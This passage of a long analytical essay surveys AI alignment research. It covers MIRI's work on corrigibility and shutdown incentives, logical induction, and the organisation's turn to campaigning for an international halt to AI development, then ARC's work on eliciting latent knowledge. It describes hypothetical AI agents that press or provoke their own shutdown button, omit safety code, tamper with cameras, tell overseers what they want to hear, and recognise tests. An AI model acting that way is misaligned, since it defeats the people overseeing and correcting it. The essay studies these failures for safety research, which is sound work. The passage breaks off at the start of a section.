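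This removes the simple incentives to prevent or provoke a shutdown, but the agent no longer cares whether the machines it builds obey the button. Suppose it writes software for construction machinery, and U_N is 10 if the software ignores the button and 9.99 if the agent includes code to stop the machinery when the button is pressed. U_S subtracts 1,000 points if the machinery keeps running after a press, but the correction f(a) adds them back. The agent therefore compares 10 with 9.99 and leaves the safety code out. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so however small the gain in U_N and however large the penalty in U_S.

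The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a new reason to press the button itself. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

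Soares and colleagues thought a different account of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. The construction problem looked harder to them, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids the construction problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs.

Some philosophers have since become less worried about an agent that wants to be switched off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving an AI that goal, on the grounds that if it escaped human control it would shut down and not hurt anyone. The paper argues that the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off is not so serious.

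### Logical induction

MIRI had more success with logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit should give it about a 10% chance of being a 7.

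*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents represents a probability of 40%. A program slowly lists theorems, and the reasoner has to set good prices for claims before the program proves or disproves them.

Suppose the reasoner prices both a claim and its negation at 40 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and be sure of collecting $1, without knowing what the claim means. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader could make unlimited money. The logical induction criterion rules this out by requiring that no trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The criterion covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in a time that grows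 no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, because a trader with unlimited computing power could calculate which claims are true.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy this criterion and that many properties of good reasoning follow from it. For example, each price must eventually settle down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high forever. The final prices are logically consistent. If no quick method predicts the digits of π, the reasoner learns to give about 10% to each claim that a distant digit is a 7. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists twelve properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the method to meet only two of them, that a computer can carry it out and that traders can't exploit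 it. They proved that the other ten follow.

The reasoner can also hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could all buy below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and all sell at 50 cents or above, where it is false, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, which guarantees a stable price. The reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is a modest step towards solving the problem of trusting a successor.

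Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the program for practical use. It is extremely slow, and in general nobody can calculate how long its beliefs will take to become good. It also can't concentrate on a question that matters for a decision. More importantly for alignment, it forms beliefs but has no goals and makes no choices, so it doesn't help anyone give an AI the right goals.

It also doesn't settle how an agent should think about actions it won't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a program that can take $5 or $10. The program searches for a proof that one choice pays more than the other. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P had a proof, the program would find it and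 take the $5. The second half of P would then be true, because in logic an if-statement with a false first part counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true. Löb's theorem then implies that P can be proved. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Similarly, once the logical induction program has ruled out a statement, it isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if the statement were true.

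### What this research needed to assume

Three assumptions may be core to MIRI's agenda. The first is that powerful AI will pursue goals coherently, meaning that it will behave as if it were maximising a single utility function. The second is that alignment has to work before the system is powerful. The third is that people must understand how such a system reasons before engineers build it. To test whether each assumption is core, we can ask whether the research would still make sense if it were false.

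The results on corrigibility depend on the AI pursuing goals. A later explainer, *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, points out that they follow directly from expected utility maximisation and need no unusual ideas about agents. They therefore apply to a real AI only to the extent that it behaves like a maximiser. An AI with no preferences about the future would have no reason to stop people from switching it off. Logical induction would be just as interesting if powerful AI had no goals, because any reasoner has to guess whether some statements are true before it can prove them. So goal pursuit is at least a working assumption of part of the agenda, but not all of it.

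The work on corrigibility would have little point, and the logic and decision theory could wait, if people could fix a superintelligence after launch as they patch ordinary software. But Soares and Fallenstein expected mistakes in early systems, and were willing to leave some of the research to the first smarter-than-human AI if people could trust its work. Their agenda depends less on getting everything right at the start than on the narrower assumption that the system must be ready in time to accept correction, since nobody could safely ask an AI with reasons to deceive people to remove those reasons.

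MIRI's statements vary in how strongly they say that understanding must come before engineering. The first version of the plan says it is "crucial that the theory come first" when mistakes can cost lives. In the revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein ask only for "certain theoretical insights" to come first. They also write that the research would make aligned systems "markedly easier" to design, instead of "drastically easier", as in the first version. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, went further in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), where he wrote that people must solve these research problems to build reliably aligned AI.

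The research is consistent with either the weaker claim or the stronger one. If engineers could align AI by trial and error, a theory of ideal agents would still be of some use, though it would be an odd first priority for a small charity. Someone who thought theory had only a modest chance of being necessary could still have chosen to work on it, because hardly anyone else was. The evidence that MIRI's leaders considered theory necessary comes from their writings.

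### An attempt to remove confusion

On another reading, MIRI's researchers studied simple idealised cases to become less confused about what it means for a physical thing to pursue a goal, without ever assuming that real AI systems would be utility maximisers.

The best support for this reading comes from Demski and Garrabrant, who describe two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He is bigger than the game and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She can't fit a full model of it in her head, she can alter her own mind, and parts of her might start working against the rest. Existing theories of ideal agents describe Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy equally well. They ask what it even means to build an agent like her, and do not offer a design for one.

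The earlier papers contain similar statements. Soares and colleagues wrote that solving the shutdown problem might require abandoning utility maximisation altogether, and they thought it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigibility would look nothing like theirs. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that poorly understood shortcuts might be enough to produce superintelligence, so they can't have assumed that its builders would follow MIRI's mathematics.

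This reading is right about design, since MIRI did not need to believe that anyone would type a utility function into a powerful AI. But the same paper on corrigibility predicts that intelligent agents will by default have incentives to deceive and manipulate, and that these will be hard to prevent whatever framework people use. This prediction is about real systems, and it would be wrong if powerful AI turned out not to pursue goals. MIRI's work therefore still relies on a weaker version of the assumption, that powerful AI will pursue goals consistently enough to have reasons to resist correction, even if it does not maximise anything exactly. This is close to step 3 of the argument for AI risk, the claim that a misaligned system can resist correction.

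### Did MIRI study the wrong kind of system?

Soares and Fallenstein knew in 2014 that some people objected that their plan sounded like general AI theory, and thought alignment researchers should concentrate on constraining AI or teaching it values. The objection has become stronger since then, because companies produced today's most capable AI by training large neural networks on data. Nobody writes U_N into a language model, so engineers have no formula to which they could add Armstrong's correction.

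A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update argued instead that MIRI relies too heavily on its own concepts. The commenter compared alignment researchers to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. The commenter thought that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that their lack of progress was therefore weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

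In MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had already answered the charge that MIRI was studying the wrong systems. They wrote that systems built from poorly understood shortcuts might become superintelligent without anyone quite knowing why, but that people would probably be unable to align them. If they are right, the success of neural networks increases the danger and is not evidence against the agenda's assumptions.

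The reply defends MIRI's worry well, but its mathematics less well. If powerful AI consists of trained networks, a theory of ideal agents will help only if somebody finds a way to apply it to them, and neither the corrigibility paper nor the logical induction paper provides one. The reply also lets MIRI count the success of opaque systems as a warning that came true rather than as evidence against its agenda. It does include one prediction that could fail, which is that people will not manage to align such systems. If companies kept building more powerful networks that they didn't understand, and these networks kept accepting correction even when they could resist it, MIRI would have to give up the claim that understanding must come first.

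## MIRI's turn from research to halting AI development

By 2017 MIRI's leaders wanted to test ideas in software as well as prove theorems. That December, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was hiring engineers. It also explained how it thought humanity could survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. The explanation starts from a good long-term future and works backwards, asking each time what would most likely have led to it:

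1. Humanity needs a long stable period in which to work out what kind of future it wants.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI projects could cause a catastrophe.
3. The likeliest way to end it is with technology that an early AGI helps to develop.
4. That AGI must be aligned, and should have only the abilities it needs for the job.
5. Its developers need a big enough lead over their rivals to spend time on safety, and must understand how their system solves problems.
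6. Leading researchers therefore have to steer towards designs that people can understand.

MIRI aimed its research at step 6. It did not believe any existing project met all the conditions in step 5. The plan depended on one careful group reaching AGI first and didn't require governments to agree on anything.

### The engineering research of 2017–2020

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. They measure the network's errors, adjust its internal numbers slightly to reduce them, and repeat this a huge number of times. Nobody designs the parts of the finished network, so it is hard to tell how it works. MIRI wanted another general method of producing capable programs, one that people could understand from the start. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that the new method did not have to beat machine learning on speed or cost. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming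 language closely linked to mathematics, and by default did not publish its results. Soares described MIRI's goal as "difficult, but possible", and thought there was a real chance of clearing up enough confusion before anyone built AGI.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. The work was also going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments. Because MIRI had kept most of the research secret, outsiders can't judge which of his three explanations is right.

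After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and expected their own next project to look unlike anything popular elsewhere. Lakatos would expect people to treat a hard core this way, but there is also a simpler explanation. MIRI's objections to mainstream methods had never depended on having a better method of its own.

### The pessimism of 2021 and 2022

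In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. The following spring, he told readers that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to die with dignity, by which he meant improving the odds of survival even if they stayed close to zero. The post's title was an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was sincere. He also warned against adopting a scheme just because everyone would die anyway if its assumptions were false. This affects what his work shows about his beliefs, since someone who takes that advice won't spend a career on a scenario they consider very unlikely merely because their work would matter a lot in it.

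Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website. He considers alignment possible, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

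Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one critical try. Researchers can experiment on weak systems and survive their mistakes. At some point they will run a system that can kill everyone, and if it is misaligned, they won't be able to learn from the error. Experiments on weaker systems help only if their lessons carry over, and he expects some problems to first appear at dangerous levels of ability. For example, an AI has little reason to pretend to be aligned until it is clever enough to see the point of pretending.

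The essay also rules out simply deciding not to build AGI. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and algorithms keep improving, so Yudkowsky expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He concluded that the first group would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal" task big enough to stop all the others. His stand-in for such a task was burning every GPU in the world, which he said he did not advocate. If all the powerful groups held back, he argued, that would only delay the disaster, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere on Earth. He mentioned this exception in passing in 2022, but it soon became MIRI's policy.

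### Policy above research

In November 2023, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave evidence at a US Senate forum. His *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still described MIRI as a nonprofit that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy during the previous year. It now had three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of such an agreement, and research. It expected the first two to take priority over research.

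MIRI gave two reasons for the change. The first was that technical work looked even less likely to succeed in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median forecast was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6. The second reason was that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and a Senate forum on AI opened with a question about each guest's probability of doom.

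Even so, MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise describes its new hope for agreements between governments as relative. A change in which plan looked more likely to work is enough to explain the switch. Suppose MIRI's leaders once gave alignment research a 5% chance of succeeding in time and a halt a 1% chance, and later changed these to 1% and 3%. If MIRI could contribute equally to either, it should switch, even though it would expect both to fail.

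Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought that MIRI's advantage in the medium and long term was research, and that it should hire more people to do experiments. She expected more from persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next one to three years. She accepted that AI was dangerous but still favored a different plan, so MIRI's plan did not follow from its beliefs about the danger alone.

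In May 2024, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy. Under the heading "Shut it Down", it said MIRI aimed to persuade major powers to end the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, worldwide. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later chose to. MIRI planned to speak bluntly because it thought ordinary political bargaining would reduce its proposals to useless compromises. It had no plans to build frightening demonstrations of AI, partly because it thought the worst abilities couldn't be shown until it was too late.

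Yudkowsky and Soares took the message to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but said it was too early to measure the effect.

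MIRI's activity in 2026 has followed the same plan. By November, it had posted a memo on its website collecting statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI, and had announced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. Aaron Scher, of the technical governance team, wrote about how the extinction threat had entered policy debates, and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed the post on MIRI's behalf.

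### Money and staff

MIRI's spending changed less than its work did. The spending figures come from its fundraising posts, including a status report from the end of 2024.

| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.73 million | Agent foundations |
| 2017 | About $1.9 million | Agent foundations and the first engineering projects |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Engineering-heavy research, until MIRI scaled it back |
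| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new plan |
| 2024 | About $5.6 million (projected) | Building the communications and governance teams |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | The book and a draft international agreement |
| 2026 | About $8 million (projected) | Communications and governance |

MIRI's 2020 spending total includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, but its team was also at its largest that year. By December 2025 it had about seven full-time people in communications, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate governance team. Its median budget for 2026 allowed $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. The research figure includes most of MIRI's governance work. MIRI says it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

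Some agent foundations researchers have had trouble continuing their work elsewhere. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that a network called AFFINE had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only relatively small amounts. The field still had no new institution to host it.

Money is not a good explanation for the change of strategy, because the change risked losing MIRI's existing donors. At the end of 2024 MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, and didn't know how many of the donors who had paid for mathematics would pay for campaigning. A year later it expected to have $10 million left. It then tried to raise $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million.

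### The proposed halt

In *TIME*, Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs. MIRI's technical governance team then worked on how such a ban could operate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team compared several scenarios, including one in which governments regulate AI lightly, as they do today, and another in which countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage. The team judged that every scenario except "Off Switch and Halt" carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

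The team published a draft treaty alongside the book and expanded it in November 2025 into *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member countries would limit the total computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The agreement sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, the Monitored Threshold, developers would need no approval and nobody would monitor them. Members could change the thresholds later.

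A limit on total computation is hard to check by counting chips alone, because a small group of chips can do the work of a large one if it runs for longer. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. A hundred would take about 290 days, so someone could break the rule with a much smaller data centre. Inspectors therefore have to know what chips are doing as well as where they are.

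Under the draft, members would track new AI chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Inspectors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and would initially need continuous physical access to the machines. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help uncover secret projects.

The coalition would also restrict some research. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a developer would need only 1/32 of the original amount after five years. A limit that was safe when countries signed the agreement might then allow a dangerous system. The draft would therefore restrict research into AI algorithms, along with work that would make violations harder to detect. According to a newsletter summary by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), another paper by MIRI researchers describes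 how governments might track important AI researchers, monitor their computers and make AI models refuse to help speed up AI research. These measures would affect scientists far more directly than a limit on data centres. They also match the exception in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wrote that both hardware and software progress would have to stop.

MIRI wants the halt to end eventually, and says that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. In its January 2024 strategy, it gave two conditions for resuming development. People must understand the relevant science far better and have good reason to trust that understanding, and they must be able to keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. MIRI set no date or test, and acknowledged that regulators might find it hard to tell when the first condition had been met. Soares has suggested that researchers should meanwhile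 work on enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into computers, because success would be easier to recognise and the risks much lower.

### What changed and what stayed

What MIRI kept through the turn is the best evidence of its hard core. These are its main claims before and after:

| Claim | 2017–2018 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI built with ordinary methods leads to catastrophe | Likely | Nearly certain, for Yudkowsky | The expected outcome is extinction |
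| There is no second try | Most designs would need years of extra work to make safe | The first critical try must succeed | Once the worst abilities can be shown, it is too late |
| Researchers can solve alignment in time | Enough progress is very possible | No plan inspires much hope | Very unlikely |
| Governments can stop AGI | Not part of the main plan | Nobody can simply decide not to build it | Unlikely, but the best hope |

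MIRI kept the first two claims and revised the others. After its own project failed, chatbots trained by ordinary methods became useful to millions of people. MIRI could have concluded that the mainstream approach was working and revised the first claim too, but it still states that superintelligence built with anything like the field's current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

MIRI also still holds that understanding must come before engineering. In 2014 it gave this as a reason for studying ideal agents, and it now makes such understanding the main condition for ending the halt it calls for.

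MIRI kept making the same claims after a research programme ended, but this would be stronger evidence if different people had been in charge after the change. Yudkowsky and Soares led MIRI's thinking in both periods and had spent much of their careers on the danger. MIRI also wrote in May 2024 that its new communications staff had to be "aligned with MIRI's perspective", so people who joined after the turn agree with those who were there before it partly because MIRI chose them for agreeing.

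### A new plan or a more rigid belief?

The simplest reading is that MIRI kept its core assumptions and changed its plan. In each period it thought that one reckless developer would be enough to kill everyone, and looked for a way to stop every such developer. Its 2017 plan relied on a careful project with help from an aligned AGI, and its 2025 plan relied on inspectors controlling chips. On this reading, agent foundations, the engineering project and the campaign all belong loosely to the protective belt, because MIRI could lose confidence in any of them and keep its account of the danger.

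This explanation fits most of the evidence, but MIRI's core assumptions were less stable than it implies. In 2018 Soares called catastrophe likely. At the end of 2024 MIRI called it extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research, and the book says that everyone will die. Yudkowsky also changed his mind about how much extra time would help, and came to make a much stronger claim than that researchers were running out of time. In a discussion under MIRI's 2024 strategy, he is quoted as saying that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would no longer be enough for today's civilisation, and that people would need to become more intelligent first.

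One explanation is that MIRI held its core assumptions more firmly because its research failed. People who can't solve a problem have a motive to decide that nobody can. But the failure was weak evidence that alignment is extremely hard, since one small team had tried an unusual approach that Soares called "blue sky" research at the time. Suppose such a project would fail 95% of the time if alignment is extremely hard, and 80% of the time if it is only moderately hard. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise their probability of "extremely hard" from 50% to about 54%. GPT-4 gave MIRI's staff a better reason to worry that time was short, but it did not show that alignment was harder than they had thought.

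MIRI can reasonably reply that its doubts about mainstream methods came before its own failure. In 2018, while Soares was still hopeful about the engineering project, he wrote that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even after major improvements in reliability. MIRI also says it will drop any belief that turns out to be wrong, and it has done this before. Yudkowsky founded it on the assumption that more intelligent beings would also be more moral, and abandoned that assumption within about three years. Its earlier doubts explain why MIRI didn't become less worried in 2020, but they don't fully explain why its public statements became so much more certain afterwards. Yudkowsky's change of mind was also more than twenty years ago, and he had far less invested in the belief he gave up.

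Critics have gone further and suggested that MIRI's position can't be tested at all. In May 2024, Matthew Barnett objected to MIRI's communications strategy on the grounds that MIRI rarely makes new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. After the book came out, he returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two colleagues at Mechanize, an AI company. They were responding to people who say that Mechanize's own work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. A halt would seem to make the problem worse. If governments banned superintelligence and nobody died, MIRI could say that the ban had worked, and its opponents could say that there had never been any danger.

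Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. One person in the discussion objected that an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can generally also say where it will be seen before then. Another agreed that this is usually true but gave the example of early inventors, who could infer from birds that flight was possible without knowing what an aeroplane would look like. The asteroid is the better comparison for a claim as confident as MIRI's. We can know that something is possible without a detailed theory, but we usually need one to know that it will almost certainly happen, and that theory should also predict something about the years before.

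A MIRI employee gave a more useful answer to a similar criticism in January 2024. He agreed that people should trust MIRI less on other subjects if real progress on alignment turned out not to be very hard. He also wrote that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. He named a premise that evidence could undermine and said what he would change if it did, but he didn't say how anyone would recognise real progress. Yudkowsky thinks existing institutions can't recognise it.

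Before MIRI called for a halt, Yudkowsky had already argued that experiments on weak systems might reveal little about dangerous ones. He did so in a 2022 essay that also dismissed the idea of just not building AGI, so the suspicion that MIRI demands a halt to protect its beliefs from tests gets the order of events wrong. The draft agreement would also still let researchers study existing models, train small ones, and find out whether systems resist correction more often as they become more capable. MIRI wants to prevent only the experiment of building a dangerous system, because it thinks this would kill the experimenters.

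### What a halt requires

A theory of ideal agents could in principle have helped even if only one developer had used it. A halt to AI development requires every country capable of building superintelligence to take part or be stopped. The halt also has to last, and somebody has to use the time well. As an illustration with made-up numbers, if there is a 20% chance that the major powers sign an agreement, a 50% chance that it then holds for long enough, and a 50% chance that people then use the delay to make superintelligence safe, the plan has a 5% chance of working. People campaigning for an agreement can easily forget the last two steps.

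MIRI's old plan also relied on political assumptions. It required a trustworthy developer with a large lead, and competition between companies and countries makes such a lead hard to keep. Unlike the old plan, the halt requires rivals to trust each other, or at least to trust the inspectors, because any government that suspects cheating has a reason to start its own secret project.

Technical work can make cheating easier to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys methods for verifying and enforcing agreements of this kind. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. It assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Those problems are the most likely to prevent an agreement, because a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres even if the inspections would work.

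On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bourgon was asked what the history of nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and germline engineering (changing human genes in ways that children inherit) can teach about restraint. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging example of inspection, but their record on prevention is discouraging because treaties have only helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, and MIRI's goal requires that no state have superintelligence.

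Yudkowsky's pessimism about institutions also creates a problem for the plan. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that if civilisation can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, then policymakers can't tell whether MIRI is right that alignment is hard. He suggested that MIRI also give them other reasons to slow down. Governments would face the same problem when deciding whether scientists had learned enough to end a halt. Enhancing human intelligence is meant to solve this, but governments would have to maintain the halt until the enhancement worked, which could take decades.

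## ARC's search for what neural networks know and why they behave as they do

MIRI wants a halt partly because it doubts that anyone will understand powerful AI systems in time. ARC is trying to produce that understanding, though in a form that computers would use and people might never be able to read. Its first report, in December 2021, was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

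### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the equipment. The AI's predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

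Some sequences keep thieves out, while others swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a theft. The predicted videos look equally good, so the AI may choose any of these sequences. But a predictor that correctly predicts a hacked camera will show a diamond must represent the hack somewhere in its calculations. This is roughly what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say the model knows about the tampering, though they admit they have no formal definition of knowledge.

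The researchers would like to get this information by asking for it. They add a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't follow.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. People know what happened in the training scenes, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score, and training, which uses only the score, can't separate them. They disagree only when the tampering is too clever for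 any viewer to notice, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Human error makes this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 10 wrong. The direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator repeats the mistakes and matches all 1,000, so training would favour the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them, because a system that plans better than its owners might fool all the cameras at once. Another option is not to build AI that picks plans by their predicted results, but they worry that such AI will be so useful that somebody will build it anyway. Bengio thinks LawZero's design can avoid the problem.

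### One plausible failure is enough

ARC looks for a solution by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter. A "breaker" then describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. Unless the builder can show that the situation makes no sense, the builder has to propose another way.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. For most of the report, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts linked by probabilities. They agree that real neural networks are messier, but they require the training method to work for a predictor that does reason this way, "regardless of how likely that is".

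The first four proposals below come from their report. The last is from a competition for solutions that ARC ran in early 2022 and described in *ELK prize results*.

| Proposal | Why it might produce an honest reporter | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and label what really happened | The labels no longer match what viewers believe | The reporter could simulate a much more careful viewer, who would still miss tricks that no human understands |
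| Have AI assistants teach people more science before they label the scenes | People would recognise more tricks | Training may give the predictor knowledge faster than assistants can pass it on to people |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is big enough, translating its concepts is more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | A direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating people may be quick on the questions used in training |
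| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | An honest reporter mentions tampering that a simulator leaves out | A simulator could choose at random among the stories that fit the video |

Any of these proposals might still work well in practice. For instance, a penalty on complexity fails only if translation is the more complicated task, and nobody knows whether it will be.

Christiano and colleagues set such a high standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find a replacement. They also say they can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to try one on a real model. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that this approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

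Researchers can use this method without thinking the failures are likely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that he was looking for algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of "egregious misalignment", meaning AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He called this an extreme and somewhat strange way for AI to go wrong. One reader found that description bizarre, because both of them agreed that optimising for almost anything produces such misalignment by default. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's competition, likewise says that the situations that defeat every known proposal "may or may not come up in practice".

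In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) exists, and a 25% chance that a year's work would bring major progress. ARC has since given up most of the approaches in its ELK report.

### From honest answers to explanations

In its later work, ARC tries to explain why a network produces a given output. Normally the predicted video shows a diamond because a diamond is in the room and the camera works. If a thief has hacked the camera, the video still shows a diamond, but for a different reason. A program with a good enough explanation of the normal case could detect that the explanation no longer applied and raise an alarm, even if no one understood the hack. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

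Nobody can prove much about a large neural network, although mathematical proof would be the safest kind of explanation. In November 2022 ARC released *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a paper about a weaker kind of reasoning that mathematicians routinely use. They presume two things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, are the standard example. Around one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n being prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, about one number in 190 would start a pair. But when n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. And because n isn't a multiple of 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to one in 127. Further corrections of this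 kind bring it to about one in 145, which is close to the true frequency. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but most mathematicians believe it because of this argument.

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from known structure without proof, and people can revise it when someone points out more structure. ARC wants a general method that lets a computer make such arguments about neural networks.

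The plan depends on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, a name taken from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. It holds that if a simple heuristic argument makes a fact look extremely unlikely, the fact has a structural reason. For example, if a network passes a million tests, something in its weights must explain that. It may have learned the task or how to recognise tests.

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to use heuristic arguments to estimate how often a small language model would produce a very rare output. This matters for safety because even one catastrophe would be unacceptable, and testers could run a model for years without seeing one. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), the new method beat plain sampling but not methods that search for inputs that cause the rare output. The talk *Low probability estimation* explains that ARC then adopted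 a more precise aim and moved to simpler networks with random weights.

### Counting prime factors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to replace sampling with mechanistic estimates, which, unlike sampling, never assume that unseen outputs resemble seen ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (August 2026), an ARC researcher explains the difference with an example about whole numbers.

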